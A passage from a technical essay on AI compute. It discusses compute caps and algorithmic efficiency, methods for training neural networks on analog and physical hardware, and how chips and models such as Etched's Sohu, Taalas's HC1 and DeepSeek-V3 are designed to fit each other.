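*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) combines a compute cap with restrictions on research, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of this gain range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose a government sets the cap at a hundredth of the compute that a dangerous model would now need. A run below the cap could produce such a model in just over four years at a threefold annual gain, and in just over one year at a sixtyfold gain. With Forethought's 13-month halving time for the compute needed, it would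 take about seven years, and restricting research would be less urgent.

For the same reason, Forethought doubts plans that let training runs keep growing while governments slow algorithmic progress, because larger runs would make scale-dependent methods both more valuable and easier to find. But the argument from directed technical change is a reason not to count on the full seven years, because a cap would itself give researchers a strong incentive to look for methods that suit smaller runs.

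## Training on analog and other physical hardware

Compute is scarce partly because digital chips use so much energy. Analog hardware, which computes with voltages or the brightness of light, might need far less. But analog machines don't all run the same program and weights identically, as digital ones do, and that consistency has let hardware and learning algorithms develop separately.

### How digital machines correct errors

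Suppose a digital circuit uses 0 volts for a 0 and 1 volt for a 1, and each component treats anything above half a volt as a 1. If noise lowers a signal from 1 volt to 0.93, the next component still treats it as a 1 and outputs 1 volt, so the error disappears. In an analog circuit, 0.93 is a valid value, so the next component can't correct it to 1. If each of 100 stages lost 1% of the signal, only 37% would remain.

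This correction is why people can copy digital programs and weights exactly. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in the abstract of his 2023 MIT talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, that digital computers can run the same model on physically different machines, but that this requires a lot of energy and precise manufacturing.

*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains that analog and digital machines can in principle compute the same functions once noise is taken into account, with precision in the analog machine playing the role of memory in the digital one. But precision is hard to add. Storing 10 bits in a single voltage between 0 and 1 volt means distinguishing steps of about a thousandth of a volt, and every further bit halves the step.

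### Multiplying with physics

The best-known analog design for neural networks is the crossbar, a grid of wires with a small adjustable device at each crossing. The device is often a memristor, whose conductance (how easily current flows) changes when it receives electrical pulses and then stays roughly constant. The conductances G store the weights, and voltages V on the rows represent the inputs. By Ohm's law, each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column add up:

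I_j = V₁G_1j + V₂G_2j + … + V_nG_nj

For example, 0.2 and 0.1 volts across conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens give currents of 0.6 and 0.5 microamps, which add up to 1.1 microamps. All the columns do this at once, so the crossbar multiplies a matrix by a vector in one step, without moving the weights. In one kind of optical chip, adjustable filters set how much of each colour of light gets through, and a detector adds up the light that does.

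Most of the hoped-for energy saving comes from leaving the weights in place. In *Neuromorphic Engineering*, Mead (2022) estimates that digital hardware uses more than 1,000 times as much energy as necessary, mainly because signals travel along wires, and that sending them off the chip takes about another thousand times as much. But Mead reports that special-purpose digital circuits have cut the energy of some operations by factors of 10 to 1,000 by keeping data local, so part of the saving doesn't require analog arithmetic.

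Analog devices have their own drawbacks. Ulmann and colleagues list variation between devices, noise, conductances that drift, and memristors that wear out when rewritten too often. A network too large for the available crossbars would require rewriting them constantly, which is slow and takes a lot of energy. When the next step is digital, the results also have to pass through analog-to-digital converters, which can use more energy and chip area than the analog computation itself.

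### Copying weights to an imperfect device

*The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026) measured how much accuracy a network loses when weights from software are copied onto analog circuits. It gave each copy of the circuit its own random mismatches in the voltages at which the transistors switch on. With mismatches of 1.3 millivolts, the copied weights gave 93.3% accuracy. Median accuracy fell to 86.7% at 3 millivolts and 76.7% at 5 millivolts, where one circuit reached only 53%. Further training on the circuits themselves raised the four worst from 53–63% to 88–96%. The circuits could still do the task, but each needed slightly different weights.

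Some analog networks still work when copied to different hardware. In *Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters*, Xi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran one trained network on an optical device, an electronic one and one that uses sound waves. With identical weights, the three devices sorted pictures of clothing into four classes with accuracies of 97.6%, 98.4% and 98.2%. This worked because a signal generator sent in the weights with each picture, so the devices did not have to store them, and a single physical component did all the multiplications, so there were no differences between components to correct. However, the network's roughly 12,000 weights must be sent to the device again for every picture, which gives up the saving from leaving weights in place.

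### Why backpropagation is difficult

If weights need adjusting on the device, the obvious method is backpropagation. Suppose a layer computes a = Wx and then z = f(a), and an error signal δ arrives from the layer above. Backpropagation computes

gradient for W = (δ ⊙ f′(a)) xᵀ
error for the layer below = Wᵀ(δ ⊙ f′(a))

where ⊙ means multiplying element by element and f′ is the slope of f. The calculation needs the stored values of x and a, the true slope of f, and the same weights W in both directions. On an analog device, x and a are voltages that vanish unless something records them. The function f is the behaviour of a real transistor, which differs from one copy to the next, and a separate circuit for the backward pass would have slightly different weights. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, call the last difficulty the weight transport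 problem.

A crossbar can do part of the backward pass itself, because voltages applied to its columns produce currents in its rows that equal Wᵀ times the input. But most such systems still calculate f and its slope digitally, so they need converters between the layers. A few optical chips do more of the computation themselves. Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim (2025) describe one from Nokia Bell Labs in *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training*. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) used a chip that multiplies by a 16 by 16 matrix to train a network on a noisy version of XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network classified 94% of its training examples correctly.

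One could instead calculate the gradients in a digital model of the device, but small errors in the model can make training change the weights in the wrong direction. Suppose a device has two stages with one weight each, and its designer models the output as y = w₂w₁x. The designer doesn't know that the stages also amplify the signal by 1.2 and 1.25, which makes the real output 1.5w₂w₁x. The input is 1, both weights start at 1, and the target output is 1.2. With a loss of ½(y − 1.2)², the gradient for w₂ is the error in y times the slope of y with respect to w₂.

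| Where the numbers come from | Output | Error | Slope | Gradient for w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealized model | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Real device | 1.5 | +0.3 | 1.5 | +0.45 |
| Output from the device, slope from the model | 1.5 | +0.3 | 1 | +0.3 |

The model's gradient is negative, so training raises w₂ instead of lowering it. Once the model's output reaches 1.2, the device's output is 1.8, and the device's error has doubled from 0.3 to 0.6.

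### Physics-aware training

The last row of the table is the idea behind physics-aware training, which Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*. It needs training examples with known answers, a device with adjustable settings θ, and a digital model of the device that a computer can differentiate. For each example, the device computes the output y, a computer compares y with the right answer, and the digital model supplies the slopes:

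θ ← θ − η (∂f_model/∂θ)ᵀ ∂L/∂y

where η is the step size and L is the loss. In the example above, a step size of 0.5 moves w₂ from 1 to 0.85 and then to 0.8125. The device's output goes from 1.5 to 1.275 and 1.219, and settles at 1.2. The model's slope is a third too small, but that only changes the size of the steps. If the device also reversed the sign of the signal and the model left this out, every step would make the error worse. The estimated gradient doesn't have to be exact, but it has to point roughly the right way.

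Using the device's real outputs matters more as networks get deeper, because a model's errors compound from layer to layer. In an example from Wright and colleagues, a device computes 2x^1.1 and a model of it computes 2.01x^1.1. The model is off by 0.5% after one layer, 3% after five and about 30% after 20.

They tested the method on laser pulses that pass through a crystal, with about 250 adjustable physical settings over five layers. The network recognized spoken vowels with 93% accuracy. Training entirely in a digital model reached at most about 40%, even though the model was very accurate. They also trained three other systems to recognize handwritten digits. A vibrating metal plate reached 87% accuracy, a transistor circuit 93%, and an optical system 97%. Much of the optical system's accuracy came from ordinary computation, since its digital part reached roughly 90% without the optics.

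Each example takes one run of the device and one backward pass through the model, regardless of the number of weights, so the number of steps grows about as it does in backpropagation. However, the backward pass still uses energy on digital hardware, and large devices are hard to model. Momeni and colleagues cite a system with 10,000 parameters as an example of a complex device trained this way. The method makes the most sense for a device that is trained once and then runs for a long time.

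### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation removes the digital model by using physics to find the gradient. It works with systems that settle into a state of lowest energy, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Its inputs are a training example, the right answer and a way to push the output slightly. The system first settles freely into a state s₀. It then settles again while a weak force, with strength β, pushes the output towards the right answer, which gives a slightly different state s_β. The update is

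θ ← θ − (η/β) [∂E/∂θ at s_β − ∂E/∂θ at s₀]

where E is the system's energy. This makes the better state easier to reach next time. *PotentialEP* (2026) describes a version with a third phase that pushes the output the other way, and explains that for a small enough β the updates amount to gradient descent.

A network of resistors settles to the voltages that minimize the power turned into heat. The slope of that power with respect to a resistor's conductance is the squared voltage across that resistor. Each resistor can therefore be updated using only the voltages across it before and after the output is pushed toward its target. Suppose one resistor connects a 1-volt input to the output, another connects the output to 0 volts, and both have a conductance of 1. The output settles at 0.5 volts, but the target is 0.7. A push raises the output to 0.52.

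| | Free voltage | Voltage with push | Change in the square | New conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First resistor | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.0196 | 1.196 |
| Second resistor | 0.50 | 0.52 | +0.0204 | 0.796 |

Multiplying the changes by a step size of 10 and subtracting them gives the new conductances. The output is now 1.196/(1.196 + 0.796), or 0.60, halfway to the target. Neither resistor needed a model of the circuit or an error signal from another layer. (Fixing the output at a slightly better value, as here, is a close relative of equilibrium propagation called coupled learning.)

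The number of phases stays at two or three regardless of the number of weights, because all the weights update at once. But a larger circuit may take longer to settle, and its voltage differences may become harder to distinguish from noise. The hardware must also compare two states that occur at different times. Momeni and colleagues report that some experiments stored the first state in ordinary memory, which reduces the energy saving, and that others used two copies of the network.

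The method also restricts the choice of network. *Lagrangian-based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) notes that the model's predictions must be the minimum of some energy function, and a standard transformer does not compute its predictions by minimizing one.

Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, trained much larger circuits with coupled learning, but only in a detailed simulation. A circuit of 147 transistors classified radar signals with 97.2% accuracy, or about 95% when the simulation included realistic mismatches and noise. The largest simulated circuit had 13,664 transistors and learned to write sentences about quantum mechanics with a vocabulary of 122 tokens. It received each word as a list of numbers from an existing digital language model, so it did not learn word meanings from scratch. At the time, the largest physical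 transistor circuit of this type had 32 adjustable elements.

### Measuring small changes

A third approach treats the device as a black box, using only the training examples and the resulting loss. The simplest version slightly changes one weight at a time and measures how the loss changes, so a gradient for N weights takes about N runs. Wright and colleagues rule out this version for networks with millions of weights.

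It is faster to change all the weights at once. Each weight i moves up or down by a small amount d, chosen at random, and the device measures the change in loss, ΔL. With s_i = +1 for up and −1 for down, the update is

w_i ← w_i − η · s_i · ΔL/d

Suppose the true gradient is (3, 1). If both weights go up by d, the loss rises by 4d, and the estimate is (4, 4). If the first goes up by d and the second goes down by d, the loss rises by 2d, and the estimate is (2, −2). The average is (3, 1), the true gradient, because the effects of the other weights cancel out over many trials. With more weights, there are more of these effects to cancel. Getting an estimate within about 18 degrees of the true gradient takes roughly nine measurements per weight, or nine million for a million weights.

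Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, argue that training can succeed with a poor gradient estimate as long as it points downhill on average, so this is the wrong number to worry about. They simulated training networks on pictures of clothing, updating the weights after every measurement. The largest networks had more than a million weights. The number of steps needed to reach 80% accuracy varied less than tenfold while the number of weights varied more than a thousandfold. In one comparison, the method eventually matched backpropagation's 91.6% accuracy, though it took more steps. A device that makes a million measurements a second could do a billion steps in about 17 minutes.

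The result is encouraging for small devices but is weaker evidence about language models. These networks reached 80% fairly easily, but harder tasks took many more steps. Constant updates can also wear out memristors. Averaging many measurements before each update reduces the wear but slows training.

### Recent experiments and their energy use

*Fully analog end-to-end online training* (Guo, Aadhi and colleagues, 2025) used the black-box method on a real optical chip. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal, 2026) trained a simulated optical network digitally, then refined it with two runs per step, where changing one setting at a time would take 3,592. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) modelled an array of memristors from measurements of real ones.

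| Source | Adjustable elements | Hardware | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 2 | Real | Points on either side of a line | Over 90% |
| *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* | 640 | Modelled from measurements | Ten classes | 95.3% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 1,247 | Simulated | Small images of digits | 98.1% |
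| Ranjan and colleagues | 1,796 | Simulated | Handwritten digits | 94.5% |

Accuracy is weak evidence here because the tasks are easy. Linear classifiers reach about 96% on Pandey and colleagues' digits. Real memristor arrays are getting larger, however. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) trained up to 8,064 devices with a method that trains each layer on its own objective, without a backward pass. Accuracy after training stayed stable for about a month, which matters because drift can erase what an analog network has learned.

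The 640-memristor array used 0.0028 joules for 15 passes through its training data, 0.0020 to change the weights and 0.0008 to read them. This total excludes the converters, the control electronics and the calculation of the updates, and it is small mostly because the task is small. If the training set had about 1,400 images, like the similar one that Pandey and colleagues used, the usual rule of 6 operations per weight per image gives about 80 million operations, at about 34 trillionths of a joule each. A B200 drawing 1,000 watts at its peak speed uses less than half a trillionth of a joule per operation. It could not get near that speed on such a tiny network, but the comparison gives no evidence that the memristors would save energy on a large one.

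An optical system has helped to train much larger networks. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024) reports training models with more than a billion weights, including transformers, by direct feedback alignment. This method replaces the transposed weights of the backward pass with fixed random numbers, so the backward pass doesn't need the network's weights. The optical unit multiplied by these numbers at up to 1,500 trillion operations per second on less than 30 watts. That power figure covers only the multiplications by random numbers, and electronics handled the rest of training. Random feedback also tends to lower accuracy, especially in convolutional and recurrent networks, according to Momeni and colleagues.

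Larger claims are mostly projections. *Lagrangian-based Equilibrium Propagation* cites a projected 10,000-fold saving for resistor networks. Wright and colleagues mention factors of over a billion, but these compare a physical system with a digital simulation of itself, which they acknowledge overstates the benefit for practical tasks. A fair comparison would run the same task on a good digital chip and a complete analog system and count all the energy each used.

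*Lagrangian-based Equilibrium Propagation* also suggests that backpropagation came to dominate by accident, as a winner of Hooker's hardware lottery. It is too early to tell whether this is true. Equilibrium propagation is at a disadvantage on GPUs, where it has to simulate the settling process, and the analog machines that would suit it are still too small for a serious comparison with backpropagation.

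### Mortal computation

Some researchers would accept that a trained network can run on only one device. In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) call computation "mortal" when its software and hardware are inseparable. When the device fails, everything it has learned is lost, much as a person's knowledge is lost when they die. Ordinary software is "immortal" because it can move to another machine.

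Hinton argues in his abstract that a computer that learns does not need to follow instructions exactly, so it could use very low-power analog parts and exploit their quirks. Its learning algorithm would have to work without a good model of those quirks, as equilibrium propagation and the black-box methods are meant to. Manufacturing could also be cheaper, because the parts would not need to be identical.

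Ororbia and Friston add an argument from physics. Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Computers use far more, and moving data to and from a separate memory chip takes nearly 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic. I think this is a good argument for computing where the data is stored, but not for mortality, since a digital chip can keep its weights next to its arithmetic and still allow exact copies. The case for mortality depends on how much more energy the imprecise parts would save.

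They also argue that general intelligence may require a system that has to sustain itself in a changing environment, as animals do. Digital models have progressed without any such need, which counts against this claim about what intelligence is.

### Energy against copying

Whether mortal hardware saves energy overall depends on how much each device must learn for itself. Suppose the billion-weight network from the first section, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations to train, processes a million tokens a day on a phone for five years. That use takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. A digital manufacturer trains the model once and copies it to millions of phones, so each phone's share of the training energy is negligible. An analog phone that learned from scratch would have to use 34 times less energy per operation to break even. If it used 100 times less per operation, it would use only about three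 times less in total.

The result changes if the manufacturer can copy approximate weights to each phone, which then only has to correct for variations in its own hardware. If the corrections took 1% of the original training, the break-even point would fall to 1.3, and a hundredfold saving would still be about 75-fold overall. *The Reciprocal tau-Cell* shows that this can work for a small circuit. It is unclear how much correction a large language model would need, or how often the phone would have to repeat it because of drift.

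The loss of weight sharing is harder to make up for. Thousands of identical digital models can each learn from different data and then average their weight changes. Hinton considers this the reason chatbots can learn so much more than any person. Averaging works only if a given weight has the same effect in every copy, which may not be true of analog devices whose physical properties differ. A new device would then have to learn by imitating the outputs of an old one, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

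A rough count of bits shows why. Copying a billion 16-bit weights transfers 2 gigabytes, while a student model imitating a teacher gets at most 17 bits from each token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000. It would take almost a billion tokens to transfer as many bits. Imitation can be more efficient than this, because the student needs only the useful part of the information in the weights and can learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. But each new device would still have to be trained.

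Hinton also points out that backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware, and concludes that big digital systems can probably learn much more than brains can, though they use more energy. This seems right for the largest models, since their training depends on many chips sharing what they learn. Analog learning looks more promising for a small sensor that has to adapt to its own surroundings anyway. For example, Guo and colleagues' chip usually recovered within about 20 seconds when the rule it had to learn changed, although it had only two weights to relearn.

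To copy its weights more accurately, an analog machine has to work more like a digital one. Ulmann and colleagues describe an intermediate design that stores each number across several memristors, each with only a few clearly separated levels. Two devices with 16 levels each can hold an 8-bit weight, and small errors in either device no longer change the weight's value. This makes reliable copying possible again, but it takes more devices and more operations to combine their outputs.

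## Designing chips and models for each other

Analog learning machines are mostly still experiments, but companies already build digital chips that suit some networks far better than others. *Beyond Moore's Law* estimates that a chip takes two to three years to develop, plus time for its software to mature, while learning algorithms often change within weeks or months. Chip designers therefore have to guess which algorithms people will be running when the chip is ready.

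### Betting on a workload

Suppose a specialized chip costs the same as a general one and is ten times as fast, but becomes useless if its workload disappears. If the workload survives with probability p, the specialized chip does 10p times as much work on average, so it is the better choice whenever p is above 10%.

The delay makes the bet harder. Suppose both chips take three years to develop and then run for four, and the workload has the same chance s of surviving each year. The general chip does one unit of work a year, or four in total. If the specialized chip does ten units in each year that its workload survives, its average total is

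10(s⁴ + s⁵ + s⁶ + s⁷)

With a one-year development time, the exponents would run from 2 to 5 instead.

| Workload's chance of surviving each year | General chip | Specialized chip, three years to develop | Specialized chip, one year to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 22.6 | 27.9 |
| 80% | 4 | 12.1 | 18.9 |
| 70% | 4 | 6.1 | 12.4 |
| 60% | 4 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

The specialized chip breaks even at about 64% a year with the long development time and 47% with the short one. At 70%, the specialized chip with the long development time does 50% more work on average than the general one, but it has a 76% chance of doing no useful work. A company that has to serve its customers whatever happens would probably buy both kinds.

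A chip built for one algorithm can still run it after a better algorithm appears, but the chip loses its value if general chips can get the same result more cheaply with the new algorithm. A method that needs a tenth of the operations, but runs only on general chips, would cancel a specialized chip's tenfold speed advantage. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of 2023, the transformer needed hundreds of times less compute than the LSTM. A chip that ran only LSTMs would therefore have been a bad investment, even if it ran them ten times as fast as a GPU.

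### Chips built for one architecture or one model

The startup Etched made this bet on the transformer. Its chief executive, Gavin Uberti, said that its chips could run only "one very narrow class of model", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Etched Takes a Risky Bet on Transformers to Topple NVIDIA*. When Etched announced its first chip, Sohu, it claimed that an eight-chip server would replace 160 H100 GPUs, which would make each Sohu as fast as 20 H100s. Etched also said it would lose the bet if a rival architecture ran faster on GPUs than transformers ran on Sohu.

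Transformers were still in use when Etched delivered its chip. AI Magazine's *Etched Emerges From Stealth With Working Chip* reports that the company had working silicon less than three years after its seed funding. eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* reports that, at the end of June 2026, it had over $1 billion in contracts but had not named any customers or released independent benchmarks. In July it shipped its first rack, to the trading firm Jane Street, and by August investors valued it at $21 billion, according to StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation*. Jane Street said it was pleased with early results, but that does not verify the twentyfold claim.

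Etched's bet on transformers also seems to have become less narrow. Its list of models running on its systems includes Mamba, which is not a transformer, alongside DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. Most of the computation in Mamba2 is matrix multiplication, so a chip that does this very well may not need to be limited to transformers.

Taalas, founded in Canada in 2023, went much further and built one model's weights into the circuit. Its first chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports that users can still change the context length and add low-rank adapters, small extra tables of weights that adjust a model's behaviour. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) gives the chip's speed as 16,960 tokens per second on about 200 watts,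 roughly 48 times as fast as NVIDIA's GPUs.

The roofline model makes this ratio plausible. Reading 16 GB of weights for every token limits a B200 with one user to about 500 tokens a second, while the HC1 doesn't have to fetch its weights. But with 100 users, the B200's limit would rise to about 50,000 tokens a second in total, not counting the time to read each user's stored keys and values.

Size is a harder problem for hardwired models. According to Taalas, the HC1 has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, or between six and seven per weight. At the same density, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, would need 200 such chips. Using only a few experts per token wouldn't reduce that number, because every expert's weights must still be built into a chip.

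Llama 3.1 8B was also a year and a half old when Taalas presented the HC1 in February 2026. AMD nevertheless agreed to buy the company, as SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported on August 6. The purchase makes more sense if Taalas can turn a new model into hardware in two months, as it promised in a statement quoted by Wccftech. A chip ten times faster than a general chip can do five years of the general chip's work in six months. If manufacturing is cheap and quick enough, a hardwired chip could pay for itself even if its model is replaced within a year.

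### Fitting DeepSeek-V3 to its chips

Changing the model to suit the chip is usually quicker than the reverse. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA had slowed down to comply with export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how this affected the model's design. Each machine held eight GPUs, and NVIDIA had reduced the bandwidth of the links between them from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. In practice, a GPU could send about 160 gigabytes per second to others in its machine and about 40 to other machines.

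V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts to choose from, and each token uses eight of them, along with a shared one. Zhao and colleagues describe an arrangement that spreads the experts evenly over eight machines. A token that needs experts in all eight crosses the slow network between machines eight times. If several of its experts are in the same machine, it crosses once for all of them, and the faster links inside the machine pass it on. DeepSeek therefore allowed each token to use experts in at most four machines. If the router picked experts at random, a token would need 5.3 machines on average, so the limit would reduce traffic on the slow network by about a quarter.

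This coupling is in the learning algorithm as well as the kernels, because the router can no longer always choose the eight experts with the highest scores, and the network trains under that restriction. There would be much less reason for the restriction if all the links were equally fast.

DeepSeek also dropped a promising 8-bit number format because its GPUs could not convert numbers to and from it efficiently. The format stores the logarithms of numbers and was meant for sending data between GPUs. In tests on models with about 7 billion weights, it gave better training accuracy than the two standard 8-bit formats. But the GPUs compute logarithms and exponentials slowly, and the conversion could add 50% to 100% to the communication overhead. This is a small example of the hardware lottery, and the evidence for it is unusually good because Zhao and colleagues tested the rejected format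 and identified what the chip lacked.

They also published requests to chip makers, including one for more precise running totals in 8-bit multiplication, because the H800's matrix units keep only 13 fraction bits when adding products. Another was for built-in circuits to compress data. They also wanted a separate processor for network traffic, because up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processor blocks were busy moving data during training instead of doing the model's arithmetic.

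### How transformers changed the chips

DeepSeek also asked for matrix units with built-in block scales, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge NVIDIA's Blackwell chips already had. NVIDIA announced Blackwell in 2024, before DeepSeek published its list of requests, so the list can't have led NVIDIA to add them. Both companies were responding to the same workload, large transformers, which spend most of their time on matrix multiplications that tolerate low precision.

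Blackwell's connections between chips also suit recent transformers. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack joins 72 Blackwell GPUs with fast links. Zhao and colleagues calculated how quickly V3 could generate text for one user if communication between experts were the only limit. The limit was 67 tokens a second over the network cards they used and about 1,200 over the rack's links. They stress that the second figure is purely theoretical, but it shows how valuable these links become once a model spreads its experts over many chips.

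Still, NVIDIA's designers did not speed up the units that compute exponentials, which attention also needs. The chip suits matrix multiplication, which nearly all networks use, better than it suits the transformer in particular.

### How similarly accelerators rank networks

Whether chips and models need to be designed together depends on how often changing the chip changes which model is best. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *A Semi-Decoupled Approach to Fast and Optimal Hardware-Software Co-Design*, measured this by simulating about a thousand image-recognition networks on over 130 accelerator designs. The designs differed in bandwidth, in the number of arithmetic units (16 to 512), and in which of three ways they moved data through the chip. For each pair of accelerators, they calculated the correlation between the networks' rankings on the two chips, both by speed and by energy use.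 A correlation of 1 means the order was the same.

| Networks | Typical rank correlation | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,017 networks for small images (CIFAR-10) | Above 0.97 | Two accelerators below 0.6 |
| 1,046 networks for larger photographs (ImageNet) | Mostly above 0.9 | As low as 0.638 for speed |

If the rankings are identical, a network that offers the best accuracy for its speed on one chip also does so on every other, because accuracy doesn't depend on the accelerator in this set-up. Hardware and algorithm are then separable in a useful sense, since a designer can make a shortlist of about 20 networks on any one accelerator and search for the best chip using only that shortlist. The best network on the shortlist can still differ between chips, because a faster chip can run a larger network within the same time limit.

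For the small-image networks, this reduced the number of combinations to simulate from about 135,000 to 3,700. Even when Lu and colleagues made the shortlist on an accelerator whose ranking had a correlation of only 0.556 with the target's, they found the same best network for all three limits they examined in detail.

These correlations are much higher than Shahriar's timings would suggest, where the fastest network on a GPU was seventh on a CPU. This is probably because the two studies compared different things. Lu and colleagues' accelerators all belong to one broad family, and their networks are all convolutional and use similar building blocks. The networks also vary a lot in size, which raises the correlation because a much larger network will be slower on almost any chip. Ranking networks of similar size would be a harder test. The result is good evidence that designers can separate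 the two choices within a family, but little evidence that they can do so when choosing between transformers and recurrent networks, or between GPUs and analog chips.

### What joint design gains

Studies of joint search usually report a large improvement, but it's often unclear how much comes from searching jointly. Shi, Sakhuja and colleagues (2020), in *Learned Hardware/Software Co-Design of Neural Accelerators*, searched for a chip and for the best way to run a given network on it. Their program proposed 50 chips in turn. For each one, it tried 250 ways of dividing and ordering the calculations in every layer, using earlier results to choose what to try next. The baseline was Eyeriss, a hand-designed accelerator, and the new chips were limited to the same arithmetic and storage resources.

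Energy multiplied by running time fell by 18.3% for the image classifier ResNet, 40.2% for the game-playing network DQN, 21.8% for a simple layered network and 16.0% for a transformer. If energy and time fell equally, an 18% reduction in the product would mean about 10% less of each. All the figures come from simulations of finished networks. They also compare a chip tuned for one network with a more general one, so part of the gain comes from specialization and could be had by tuning the chip alone.

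One of their tests shows the coupling more directly. When they ran DQN on its new chip with an older program for arranging the calculations, the best result was 52% worse than the Eyeriss baseline. The new chip beat the baseline only with the new software, so a hardware team that tested it with the old software would have rejected it.

A more recent study, Ding and Shang's *Learning to Formulate* (2026), separates the contributions. It describes a system in which an AI agent writes a design task as a mathematical problem, a conventional solver finds the best answer, and tests check the result. Ding and Shang applied the solver to Ventus, an open-source GPU design, running a language model with half a billion weights. The table shows how many clock cycles each approach needed, as a fraction of the original design's. The last column shows what the fraction would be if the separate savings multiplied.

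| Task | New software only | New chip only | Both | Product of the separate results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a prompt | 0.758 | 0.440 | 0.377 | 0.334 |
| Generating text | 0.934 | 0.454 | 0.428 | 0.424 |

Ding and Shang emphasize that joint design produces a system 2.2 times as fast as changing the software alone. But compared with changing the chip alone, it needs only 6% fewer cycles to generate text and 14% fewer to read a prompt. The combined saving is no larger than the product of the separate ones. On this evidence, most of the benefit came from a better chip, and the two kinds of improvement were nearly separable.

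In another of their experiments, the best choices of chip and software depended on each other. They added a way of multiplying matrices in larger tiles, which needs 173 registers (the small stores closest to the arithmetic units). On the original chip, the larger tiles were slower than the smaller ones. Adding registers didn't help while the software used small tiles. When the search could change the tiles, registers and cache together, the best design used the large tiles and was 2.93 times as fast as that experiment's starting point. A team that could change only the chip or only the software would not have found this design. However, Ding and Shang chose these options themselves, and they don't claim that the agent discovered the combination.

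All of the Ventus results come from simulation or from estimates based on it. In one test, the solver's simpler cost model predicted that its best designs would need about 33.3% of the original cycles, but in a full simulation they needed 79.1% to 89.9%. In the same test, the joint design was slower at reading prompts than the design that changed only the chip. On a real chip, NVIDIA's GB10, the agent's programs ran layers of an 8-billion-weight model 7.5% faster than the serving program SGLang, but this test changed only the software.

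The chips also fitted their model very closely. Chips that the solver chose for Qwen2.5, a small transformer, needed 3 to 5.6 times as many cycles as the baseline to run two others, GPT-2 and Pythia. A chip meant for transformers in general can end up suiting only one of them unless its designers test it on several.

In these two studies, "software" means the program that runs a fixed network. Fewer projects change the network and the hardware together. *A3C3* (Yildirim, Huang and Chen, 2026) reviews several, including SkyNet, a network that finds objects in pictures taken by drones. Its designers timed possible building blocks on a small GPU and an FPGA (a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture) before deciding how to combine the blocks. The resulting network has only about 400,000 weights. It shrinks the image just three times, because almost a third of the objects fill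 less than 1% of the picture.

### Whether separate design is obsolete

*Beyond Moore's Law*, by Amir Yazdanbakhsh, calls the tradition of designing hardware and software separately "increasingly obsolete". General-purpose processors once improved so fast that few people needed to fit software and chips to each other, but they no longer do. The essay's best examples are specialized machines. Anton, a 2008 computer for simulating molecules, was 500 times as fast as ordinary hardware, and Google's TPU did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt on neural networks.

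The essay's history of general-purpose computers is less encouraging for joint design. IBM had its hardware and software engineers work together from the start on Stretch, an early supercomputer that introduced important ideas but failed commercially. IBM then moved to the System/360, whose standard set of instructions let the same programs run on machines with different internal designs. Like Stretch, later designs that relied on a close fit between processor and compiler, such as the EPIC architecture, failed commercially, partly because the compilers weren't ready.

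Most new methods also still run on general-purpose chips. FlashAttention, Mamba and DeepSeek's compressed attention all first ran on GPUs designed before those methods existed. Their inventors took months to fit each method to the chip, but did not have to wait for a new one. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3's designers could change the model's router immediately but could only ask for a better network processor.

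Calling separate work on chips and algorithms obsolete is therefore too strong. Chip designers and algorithm researchers can still work separately if both keep to a common set of operations. This set is narrower than a general-purpose instruction set and consists mainly of large matrix multiplications in a few number formats. Yazdanbakhsh himself recommends chips that combine fixed circuits for the most important operations with a flexible part for new ones, even if this makes them somewhat less efficient, and he warns that designing only for transformers could hold back alternatives. He also speculates that joint design may be doubling the performance of generative AI about every 12 months, but gives no measurements to support this.

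### Lead times and AI-assisted chip design

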